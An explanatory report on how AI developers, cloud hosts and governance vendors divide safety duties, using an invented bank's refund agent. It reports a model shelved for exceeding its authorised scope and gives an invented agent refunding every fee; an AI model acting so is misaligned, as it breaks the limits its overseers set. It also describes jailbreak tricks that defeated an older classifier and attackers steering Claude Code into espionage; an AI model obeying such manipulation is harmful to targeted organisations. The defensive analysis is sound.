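# AI governance vendors and model developers' safety teams: what each covers and where the gaps lie

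## The parties between a model and its users

Most organisations that use large language models, the AI systems that write text, computer code and instructions for other software, rent them rather than train their own. The developer is the company that trains a model and sets the rules for its use; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The customer is the company or public body that deploys the model. Customers often buy through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs a developer's model on its own infrastructure. Google is both a developer and a cloud host. The user is a member of the public or one of the customer's employees, and often cannot tell which model they are using.

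Model developers and independent vendors both provide protection against harm. The developer publishes a usage policy, which sets rules on what people may do with its models, and builds safeguards into and around the models. Vendors sell the customer different controls. Some are guardrails, which are filters or rule checks that run outside the model and that the customer chooses and configures. Others limit what AI systems may do inside the company. Governance platforms record a company's AI uses, assess their risks and collect proof that people follow the rules. How much any of these controls can do depends first on whether the party operating it sees the request and can stop it.

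### An invented bank

The example is an invented bank that runs a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as writing replies. This one uses a developer's model, which the bank accesses through a cloud host. It can read account records and refund small charges up to a limit the bank has set. Bank staff also use a general assistant, a chat program for drafting letters, summarising documents and asking questions on any subject. Here "customer" means the bank, and "account holders" means the people who keep their money there.

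### One refund request, there and back

Suppose an account holder logs in and writes that the bank has charged the same card fee twice and should refund one. The message goes first to the bank's application, which already has the person's identity from the login. The application combines the message with the bank's standing instructions (refund only mistaken fees, pass anything about fraud to a human) and a description of the tools the agent may use, then sends it all on as one text. Microsoft calls this text a metaprompt in its guidance on who is responsible for which part of an AI system. Before the text reaches any other company, the bank can see all of it and can block any part, end the chat, or hand it to a person.

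The request next reaches the guardrail, if the bank has one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one as part of Bedrock, its service for using models from many developers. According to AWS's documentation, it checks the incoming text against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If a policy blocks the text, the user receives a message that the customer wrote beforehand, and AWS discards the model's work on the request. Other companies sell guardrails that sit in a gateway between the application and the model. Whoever operates the guardrail handles the text, so a bank that sends its traffic through an outside vendor's service, rather than running the vendor's software on its own machines, adds one more company that could see the request.

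The request then reaches the cloud host, whose machines run the model. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that its own Bedrock team runs. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the prompts (the texts that go in) or the replies.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes what AWS, as the host, may do with customer traffic. For some models, AWS keeps traffic for a limited time so that automated systems can check it for abuse. For certain Anthropic models, AWS staff may also read traffic flagged by a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to the whole service.

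The customer can also forbid AWS to keep anything, but under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS then refuses its requests to any model that requires retention. Some developers make human review a condition of access to their models, even though AWS does the reviewing and doesn't pass the content on to them.

When the text reaches the model, the developer has one more way to block the request, even if its staff can't see it, because the model's training may lead it to refuse. A request to return a duplicate fee gives no cause for refusal. The model first returns a short structured instruction to look up the account's card fees. Because the model can't access the bank's records directly, the bank's application does the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends everything back by the same route. The model then returns an instruction to refund one fee, which the application carries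 out, or declines if the refund exceeds the ceiling. After a refund, the text goes to the model a third time, and the model tells the account holder that the money is on its way.

By the second trip in this loop, the cloud host has received the account holder's fee records as well as the complaint, because the model can only work on what the application sends it. Only the bank's own software moves the money, so that software is the last place where anyone can stop a bad refund.

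The guardrail also checks the model's replies before they reach the user. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, once the input has passed, the software checks the response against the configured policies and can replace a blocked reply with a preset message. The software company Redpanda sells a gateway that can also mask personal data, replacing an email address with a placeholder and leaving the rest of the reply intact.

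### The same request by other routes

If the bank had bought its model differently, different people could have read the same request. Access can vary even within Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models. Microsoft bills customers who buy Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Foundry, but Anthropic operates the service, even on Microsoft's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic also keeps content that its safety systems have flagged for review. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in Foundry itself and does not make prompts or replies available to OpenAI. Microsoft's software filters prompts and replies in real time, and authorised Microsoft employees may read samples that its abuse monitoring has flagged, unless Microsoft has granted the customer an exemption.

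On Google's cloud, authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts, and Google may cut off a customer. For some of Anthropic's most capable models, Google Cloud also requires the customer to allow sharing with Anthropic. If a bank buys directly from a developer, there is no separate host, and the developer's own checks apply to every reply. OpenAI, for instance, may run additional checks before a reply begins to appear. If a check fails, the request stops and the user sees none of the reply.

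At the far end of the range, anyone can download and run the model. A bank that does this needs no cloud host, and the developer is no longer involved after delivery. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), a briefing paper on safety measures throughout a model's life, says that developers of downloadable models have difficulty tracking how people use them.

"Can see" may mean that a classifier scores a text without keeping it, that a copy is stored, or that an employee reads the copy. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, the company keeps prompts and outputs for a limited period. By default no Anthropic employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.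 The distinction matters to a bank because its account holders are more likely to object to a stranger reading their complaint than to a program scoring it.

### Five kinds of failure

The controls along this chain guard against different kinds of failure. Five kinds cover most of what can go wrong, and each has a simple example at the invented bank.

| Failure | Meaning | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
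| Misuse | A person deliberately uses a model to do harm | An employee uses the general assistant to write software that steals passwords. |
| Scope violation | An agent does something it had no authority to do, without a user intending it | Asked to return one duplicate fee, the agent refunds every fee the account holder has paid that year. |
| Use-specific failure | An output is wrong, unfair or unlawful in one particular use, though harmless in general | The agent tells an account holder that a fee is final when the bank's own rules entitle her to a refund. |
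| Data exposure | Confidential information reaches someone who should not have it | The agent describes one account holder's transactions to another. |
| Supplier failure | Harm comes from a fault, change or breach at a company the customer depends on | The developer replaces the model with a new version, and the agent starts to turn down refunds that it used to grant. |

Misuse differs from scope violation in what the user intended. An account holder who tricks a bank's agent into paying out far too much is misusing it, but the same overpayment is a scope violation if the agent makes it on its own. One incident can also be of two kinds. An agent that opens the wrong person's records has exceeded its authority, and if it then reads them out, it has also exposed data.

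Any general filter will have trouble catching failures that are specific to one use. For example, a model might wrongly tell a bank customer, "This fee is final." Nothing in that sentence is violent, secret or criminal, and in most conversations at most banks it would be true. Only someone who knows the bank's refund rules and the customer's account can see that it is wrong.

A supplier can fail its customers even while its service keeps working. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, and AWS offered it on Bedrock only to customers who agreed to let AWS keep their prompts and replies and share them with Anthropic. Many companies had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data away from model developers. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had given security teams no warning, and that anyone holding the right key could change the terms for a whole account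 with one command. It also found that the two suppliers contradicted each other about where the data went. AWS had written that the data would leave AWS's boundary, while Anthropic's support page said it would stay in the customer's AWS environment.

The complaint is somewhat overstated, because AWS switched nobody over without consent and the terms for older Claude models did not change. But the terms for the new model have since changed again. According to AWS's documentation as of October 2026, AWS does not share content with model developers, and its own staff do any human review a developer requires. A bank that had told its account holders about the June arrangement would have been giving them wrong information by the autumn, without having changed anything itself.

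### What each party can see

A developer sees little of each customer's business, but it sees many customers, which is an advantage against misuse. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look harmless alone, and the pattern shows only when someone views them together. Anthropic makes the same point about state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns. If an attacker spread such a campaign over the accounts of twenty companies, each company might notice a couple of odd messages and dismiss them.

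The second half is a handicap, first because the developer may not know who is asking. All requests from the bank's agent arrive under the bank's name. OpenAI recommends that customers attach an identifier for each end user, scrambled so that it reveals no name or email address, but does not require this. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to the GPT-5 model repeatedly score as high-risk first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue. For models with strong hacking skills, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation over suspicious activity if the organisation does not send identifiers, but may cut off only the user involved if it does. One fraudster using the bank's agent could in principle leave every account holder without it.

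The developer also lacks most of the information it would need to judge a refund. If it stored the request, it could read the bank's instructions and the attached fee records, but it could not tell whether those records were right or what a clerk had promised the account holder by phone. The same limit applies to scope violations. OpenAI has safety alerts for what it labels "potentially unintended" data access, data transfer and destructive activity. The word "potentially" is accurate because, from outside, an agent deleting a thousand records on instruction looks much like one deleting them by mistake. The customer knows, or can find out, whether the deletion was intended.

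The bank, by contrast, knows its rules, account holders and staff, and can check a reply against all of them. The World Economic Forum's framework likewise makes the party that adapts a model for a task, rather than its creator, responsible for evaluating the context and risks of the use. But the bank cannot see any other company's traffic. Most of its vendors cannot either, because a guardrail or agent control that runs inside the bank works only on the bank's traffic, however many other clients the vendor has. Cloud hosts do serve many customers, but their abuse monitoring searches for violations of usage terms and, like the developer's, would not detect a wrong answer about a card fee.

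Anthropic has been working on an arrangement that joins the two views. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that scan a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials. The customer's own staff follow up the flags, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Wells Fargo is one of the companies that helped to shape the scheme, and Anthropic's announcement quotes the bank: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* attributes the statement to the bank's head of information security. The detection is meant to catch attackers, though, and if a bank's agent wrongly refuses someone a refund, the bank is still the only party with the records to notice.

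## What developers do before release

Before the invented bank sends its first request, the developer has written rules for the model's use, trained the model to follow them and tested whether it does. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) attributes these steps to one group, the Safeguards team, which also watches for misuse after release.

### Writing the usage policy

Anthropic's team starts from five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and autonomy-related. Staff consider how likely a misuse is and at what scale it could happen. Anthropic uses this approach to structure discussion and does not assign formal grades, so customers have no score to compare with their own risk assessments.

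Staff also revise the rules as they learn how people use the models. In the year before the latest revision, Anthropic found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the old policy already banned this, but the rules were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so the company combined them into one section. The new version, which took effect on 12 November 2026, also adds rules for cases where Claude controls physical equipment. Anthropic loosened other rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the policy no longer has a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns and no longer lists journalism as a high-risk use.

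The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective 20 November 2026 replaces one from October 2025. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), OpenAI now explicitly bars people from using its models to train competing ones, sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses and requires prior approval for uses linked to national security and law enforcement.

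Another change affects vendors that sell protection to customers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models will need the company's approval, but an application that only builds a model into its own features will not. Infobae gives model routers and AI gateways as examples of such services. The rule covers a vendor that offers clients OpenAI's models through its own gateway, but not the bank's refund agent. The vendor therefore needs OpenAI's permission to sell its filters on that route.

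### Outside experts and training

Anthropic also tests the policy with outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. They point out areas of concern, and staff then put difficult prompts to the model and compare its answers with the policy's aims. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. The company then put a banner on Claude.ai, its chat site, that sent people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote.

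That fix worked only on Anthropic's own site. A company that had built an assistant on the same model would have had to know that a warning was needed and add its own.

Other findings lead to changes in the model itself. Fine-tuning is a late stage of training that adjusts how a model behaves. When tests turn up harmful replies, Anthropic's Safeguards team can ask the fine-tuning staff to change the reward model, a separate program that scores replies during training so that the main model learns to produce the kind that score well. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation. Anthropic wanted Claude to respond with care because a flat refusal could leave a person in distress without help.

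OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi went through a revised version line by line and complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach the model little about hard cases. He also noticed that OpenAI had moved the principle about controlling side effects down to a level where a user can explicitly override it. This matters for agents, though he reports a view that it changes little, given what users could already do. At the bank, an agent refunding the fee might also close a disputed card as a side effect. The bank would want its own software to prevent that, whatever the principle's rank in the Model Spec.

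### Testing the finished model

Before a release, Anthropic tests whether the model follows the usage policy on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm. The test prompts include clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations that become harmful gradually. Other Claude models grade the replies, and people review the grading. Model graders can mark far more replies than people could read, but a grader from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it grades. Anthropic does not say how many replies people review.

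For weapons and cyberattacks, the company and its partners in government and industry run uplift tests, which measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Staff describe how an attacker might use the new ability and then test the safeguards against that attack.

To test for political bias, staff write pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints and score the two answers for factuality, comprehensiveness, equivalence and consistency. They also add details like gender, race or religion to prompts on subjects such as jobs and healthcare, and compare the answers for bias.

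Tests sometimes lead a developer to change the product around the model. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and send spam. Before launch, the company built new ways to detect this and added the option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. It also added protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

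OpenAI has described similar work on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and then had both staff and outsiders try to break it. By OpenAI's own account, these tests show that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that now take part in testing.

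### Thresholds for severe dangers

For a few grave dangers, developers decide in advance what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. One such plan is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten as version 3.0 in February 2026. According to Anthropic, its thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields such as AI itself. Anthropic commits to stronger security and tighter release conditions when a model crosses a threshold.

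A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic wrote it to comply with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, and with other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains its decisions on whether to keep developing and deploying its models.

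A company can change its voluntary safety policy whenever it wants. Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that Anthropic had rewritten its policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

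OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy that sets precautions according to the risks a model presents. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two levels for each, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even inside the company building it.

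Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company strengthens its protection against theft and, before launching it externally, reviews a written case that the risk is acceptable.

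None of the three companies has a threshold for a model giving a bank customer the wrong answer. Their frameworks cover catastrophes, and nearly all of a bank's problems with its refund agent would be far less severe.

### One model restricted, the next shelved

Pre-release tests can lead a developer to restrict or pause its work, as happened with OpenAI's two Astra models. On 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later it announced a pause in some model work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days earlier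 that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. It isolated its development systems more strictly, began to monitor everything the model did inside the company and introduced an evaluation that can block a model from internal use. By early September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, its highest, meaning that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, while only a small group of trusted testers received the strongest hacking abilities. Crossing the threshold therefore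 led to a delay, extra safeguards and restricted access, but OpenAI still released the model.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model was not publicly released in October.

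That failure is a scope violation. A developer can test for it without knowing anything about banking, by giving a model a task with a stated limit in any setting and counting how often the model exceeds it. The decision kept a model that had failed in this way from every prospective customer, without any of them having to act. But passing such a test shows only that a model kept to the limits the developer wrote for the test. The model might still exceed a refund ceiling described in two lines of the bank's instructions, and the bank can check that with little work.

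### What customers must do in high-risk uses

Developers' usage policies leave some of the protection to customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the bank, even if it buys Claude through a cloud host, and the account holder who types into the bank's chat window. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a company with a public chatbot may be answerable for how its users behave, and suggests that companies check whether their terms of use cover this. Anthropic reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with some government customers.

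Anthropic sets extra duties in eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. When the model makes a recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, "a qualified person must meaningfully review" it before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The individual "must be clearly told that AI was used to produce it".

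Anthropic's policy defines finance as recommendations about particular investments and advice on a person's own taxes, and credit as decisions on loans, credit lines and similar products. Refunding a card fee appears to be neither, so the bank's refund agent would fall only under the general duties that Anthropic sets for every public chatbot and agent. The bank must tell people that they are dealing with AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the interface, and ensure that the agent's actions comply with the policy.

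If the bank then lets the same agent raise overdraft limits, the agent is handling credit, and a person must review each recommendation, even a favourable one. Anthropic waives review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for credit. If the agent only applies a fixed formula and exercises no judgement about the individual, the high-risk duties no longer apply. Changing one feature of the agent could therefore bring the bank under the high-risk rules or take it out of them, and whoever makes the change needs to know that.

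Anthropic's current rules also cover tools that account holders never see. The 2025 revision had required human review and disclosure only for outputs shown to consumers. The new list includes creditworthiness assessments that feed into lending decisions, so a scoring tool that only loan officers use now needs both.

The version OpenAI has just replaced had a related rule that prohibited critical decisions about finance, education, housing, migration or employment without human involvement, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI заборонила ChatGPT давати медичні та юридичні поради* (Головне в Україні).

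Developers have few ways to check whether customers follow their usage policies. Anthropic can warn or cut off a customer that breaks its policy, but it sees at most the request and the reply. It could not distinguish a loan officer who studies each recommendation from one who approves two hundred an hour without reading them.

### What developers tell customers

Developers publish a system card alongside a new model, describing how the model did in testing. Anthropic says its cards cover results on standard benchmarks, known limitations and risks, findings from safety tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and information about training. Customers can use the cards to compare models and spot known weaknesses. The cards cannot include results for the bank's own instructions, refund rules and records, because the developer has none of these when it writes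 the card.

Cards also leave out things developers do know. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 items they could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the researchers revised the items in between, so part of the drop may come from harder questions. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use.

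A bank would benefit most from the information about use that system cards leave out. For example, it might want to know how often other companies' customer-service agents give wrong answers.

### What the bank still has to test

Even if the bank's chosen model had excellent results in every test, checking the agent's answers about fees still takes a set of questions with known right answers, which only the bank can supply. Those answers also depend on more than the model. If the agent's instructions quote last year's fee schedule, a faultless model will still give wrong answers.

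In Anthropic's bias tests, staff add a person's race or gender to a prompt and look at what changes. Account holders rarely mention either when they complain about a fee. But the agent might refund 60% of the complaints written in fluent English and 45% of those written in broken English, even if the two groups have equally good grounds. People born abroad would then lose money although no prompt stated a protected characteristic. Someone would have to compare outcomes over many real complaints to see the gap, and only the bank can judge whether the grounds were equal.

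Whether the use is lawful depends on where the bank operates, what it has promised in its contracts and which decisions it hands to the agent. Developers acknowledge that complying with a usage policy does not guarantee that the use is lawful. OpenAI calls its rules "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

Agents need to be tested more than once. Naresh Raheja, a specialist in AI risk and former US banking supervision official, warns in Mediafax's *Băncile americane, în alertă din cauza inteligenței artificiale. Ce riscuri au descoperit* that agents in use may behave in ways that nobody saw in the initial tests. A bank could start by running a few hundred settled fee disputes through the complete agent and comparing the agent's decisions with its staff's, then repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the bank changes its rules.

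## How developers detect misuse after release

Once the bank's agent is in use, people can send it requests that no tester thought of, and the developer has to notice misuse as it happens or soon afterwards. At Anthropic, automated systems scan requests and replies in real time and can change or stop a reply. The company warns or closes accounts that keep breaking the rules. Other tools and a team of investigators look for abuse that is visible only across many conversations.

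### Classifiers that read traffic as it flows

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has instructed or fine-tuned to recognise particular violations. Several can check the same conversation at once, each for a different harm. If a bank employee asks the general assistant for software that steals passwords, a classifier for malicious code may flag the request while the others do not. Anthropic also computes digital fingerprints of images that people upload to its own products and compares them with databases of known child abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists much the same tools, along with user reports and staff review.

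The classifiers have to read an enormous amount of text, and running a capable model over all of it is expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut the cost for one subject: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

While a model writes a reply, it computes long lists of numbers for every word. Anthropic feeds these numbers into a probe, a simple formula that weights them and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks so far. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system uses a running average of the scores because one odd word could push the score up. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, checks the request and the reply together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's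 score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and a high enough score stops the reply. The combination does better than either part alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic's previous system judged replies without the requests that led to them. Attackers got past it by having the model use harmless-sounding code names, or by splitting a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Reading both sides of the conversation helps because a reply in code looks much more suspicious next to the request that set up the code. These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

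According to the same paper, OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but the first only identifies text on a sensitive topic such as biology.

### What happens to a flagged request

If a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the text the model receives so that the model answers more cautiously. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether. A customer might find the added instructions hard to spot, since their effect could look like an ordinary change in the model's behavior.

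With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began sending flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user when this happens. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's replies to train a competing one. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad, so Opus 4.8 answers most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones.

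In Anthropic's own hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round them. Outsiders in a programme that paid for successful attacks did try, and spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them at scale, so the live classifiers depend on the later stages of detection.

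### Refused requests and running costs

The newest classifiers cover more than weapons questions and block more requests. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but will still block some harmless uses and are more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. It reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct flags and false alarms.

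*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These results can all be right because the rate depends on what people ask. A bank's customer-service agent might go months without triggering a biology classifier, while a hospital laboratory could trigger it all day.

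Better measurements exist for the older and narrower weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless requests, compared with 23.7% and 0.38% for the first generation. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. Of every 100,000 requests, a probe sent about 5,500 to a larger classifier, and the system flagged about 50 for refusal. A few of those flags may have been correct, since Cunningham and colleagues measured the rate over all traffic, not only harmless requests.

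The fall from 0.38% also overstates the progress. In the paper's comparison, the previous system refused 0.073% of requests, so the new one cut refusals by about a third. The comparison gives more support to the saving in computing, since the previous system needed nearly thirty times as much.

Security also improved. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, though one success is too few to estimate a precise rate. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

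### Warnings, bans and appeals

Stopping one reply doesn't stop someone from trying again, so developers also act against accounts. Anthropic investigates repeated violations and may send a warning or, in severe cases, close the account. It also tries to block people who open accounts fraudulently. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones before it warns the user or restricts or closes the account. Users can appeal by email.

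According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. Bans rose about eightfold from the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts (January 2026 edition). It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition).

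Anthropic reported that from July to December 2024 it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about one for every 24 appeals. Appeals succeeded more often in 2026, which could mean that the company makes more mistakes or that its reviewers have become more willing to admit them.

Anthropic publishes one total for all account bans, so the figure doesn't measure misuse alone. It includes people banned for opening an account from a country Anthropic doesn't serve or for breaking its terms of service. The number of bans reversed is also a poor guide to how many were mistakes, because someone banned wrongly may switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

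OpenAI publishes no comparable worldwide totals. Its *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government data requests and child safety, including 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. A separate report covers moderation in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content. The suspension figure is therefore higher than the number of suspended accounts. The EU report covers services including ChatGPT, but not the API that businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

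A fault can also cause wrongful bans. According to the notices in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), OpenAI told users on 5 June 2026 that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and it spent part of the day restoring them. For a business customer, such a suspension would be a supplier failure.

### Patterns across many conversations

A propaganda operation might ask for a thousand polite comments about a politician, each in a separate conversation and each something an ordinary supporter could have written. To find such cases, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, which summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for problems with the account as a whole. Anthropic applies this method to tools that let Claude operate a computer and to possible hacking. Another tool groups conversations by topic, so staff can see how people use Claude without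 reading individual chats.

People do much of the threat intelligence work. Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with typical use, looking for signs such as a sudden spike. They check their findings against industry reports and public code collections, and they watch social media, messaging services and hacker forums for discussions of how to abuse the models. Outside sources can lead them to an account that no classifier flagged.

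Summarizing across conversations requires storing them, which many business customers don't allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* notes that the older safeguards for such customers screened requests one by one, and so could miss an attack spread over several.

### An operation against about fifty organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Powered 90% of Chinese Espionage Campaign* reports that the targets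 included chemical manufacturers, financial firms and government bodies, and that the attackers got into only a small number of them. The operation was new in that the model carried out most of the attack with little human intervention.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now worked this way. It describes an espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations in fields including education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance and government. Anthropic traced the operation to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates.

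The group looked for unknown flaws in security products, studied the networks of foreign governments, wrote malicious software and collected public documents on military subjects, all in parallel. A lead agent split tasks among other agents, and some of the work went on while the operators were away. The operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that the model could pick up where it had left off. The group took student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to find related activity.

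Much of this work could come from honest people. Security researchers routinely look for flaws in products, and many analysts collect military documents that governments have published. Even the account that collected the documents might have looked like a hardworking analyst's. The misuse became clear only when someone connected the separate lines of work with the saved passwords and the list of targets.

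None of the fifty organisations could have done that. Each could at most have seen suspicious activity on its own network, but not the instructions behind it or the other targets. If several had pooled their records through a national cybersecurity agency, they might have found that the same machines were attacking all of them, but they still couldn't have read the conversations with Claude.

A vendor of governance platforms or guardrails would have seen even less. The attackers weren't its clients, and the attack reached the targets over the network like any other, involving no AI use on their side that the vendor could record or filter.

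Nearly everything the public knows about the operation comes from Anthropic. The company chose its cases as the most notable it had found, so readers can't use them to estimate how much misuse it misses. It also doesn't explain in its account what first drew attention to the group. Detection took time. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a single month, and the group had taken the student data before Anthropic shut it out. Other attackers in the report took only hours to go from first breaking into a software company to copying its data in bulk.

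### Misuse that a developer sees only in part

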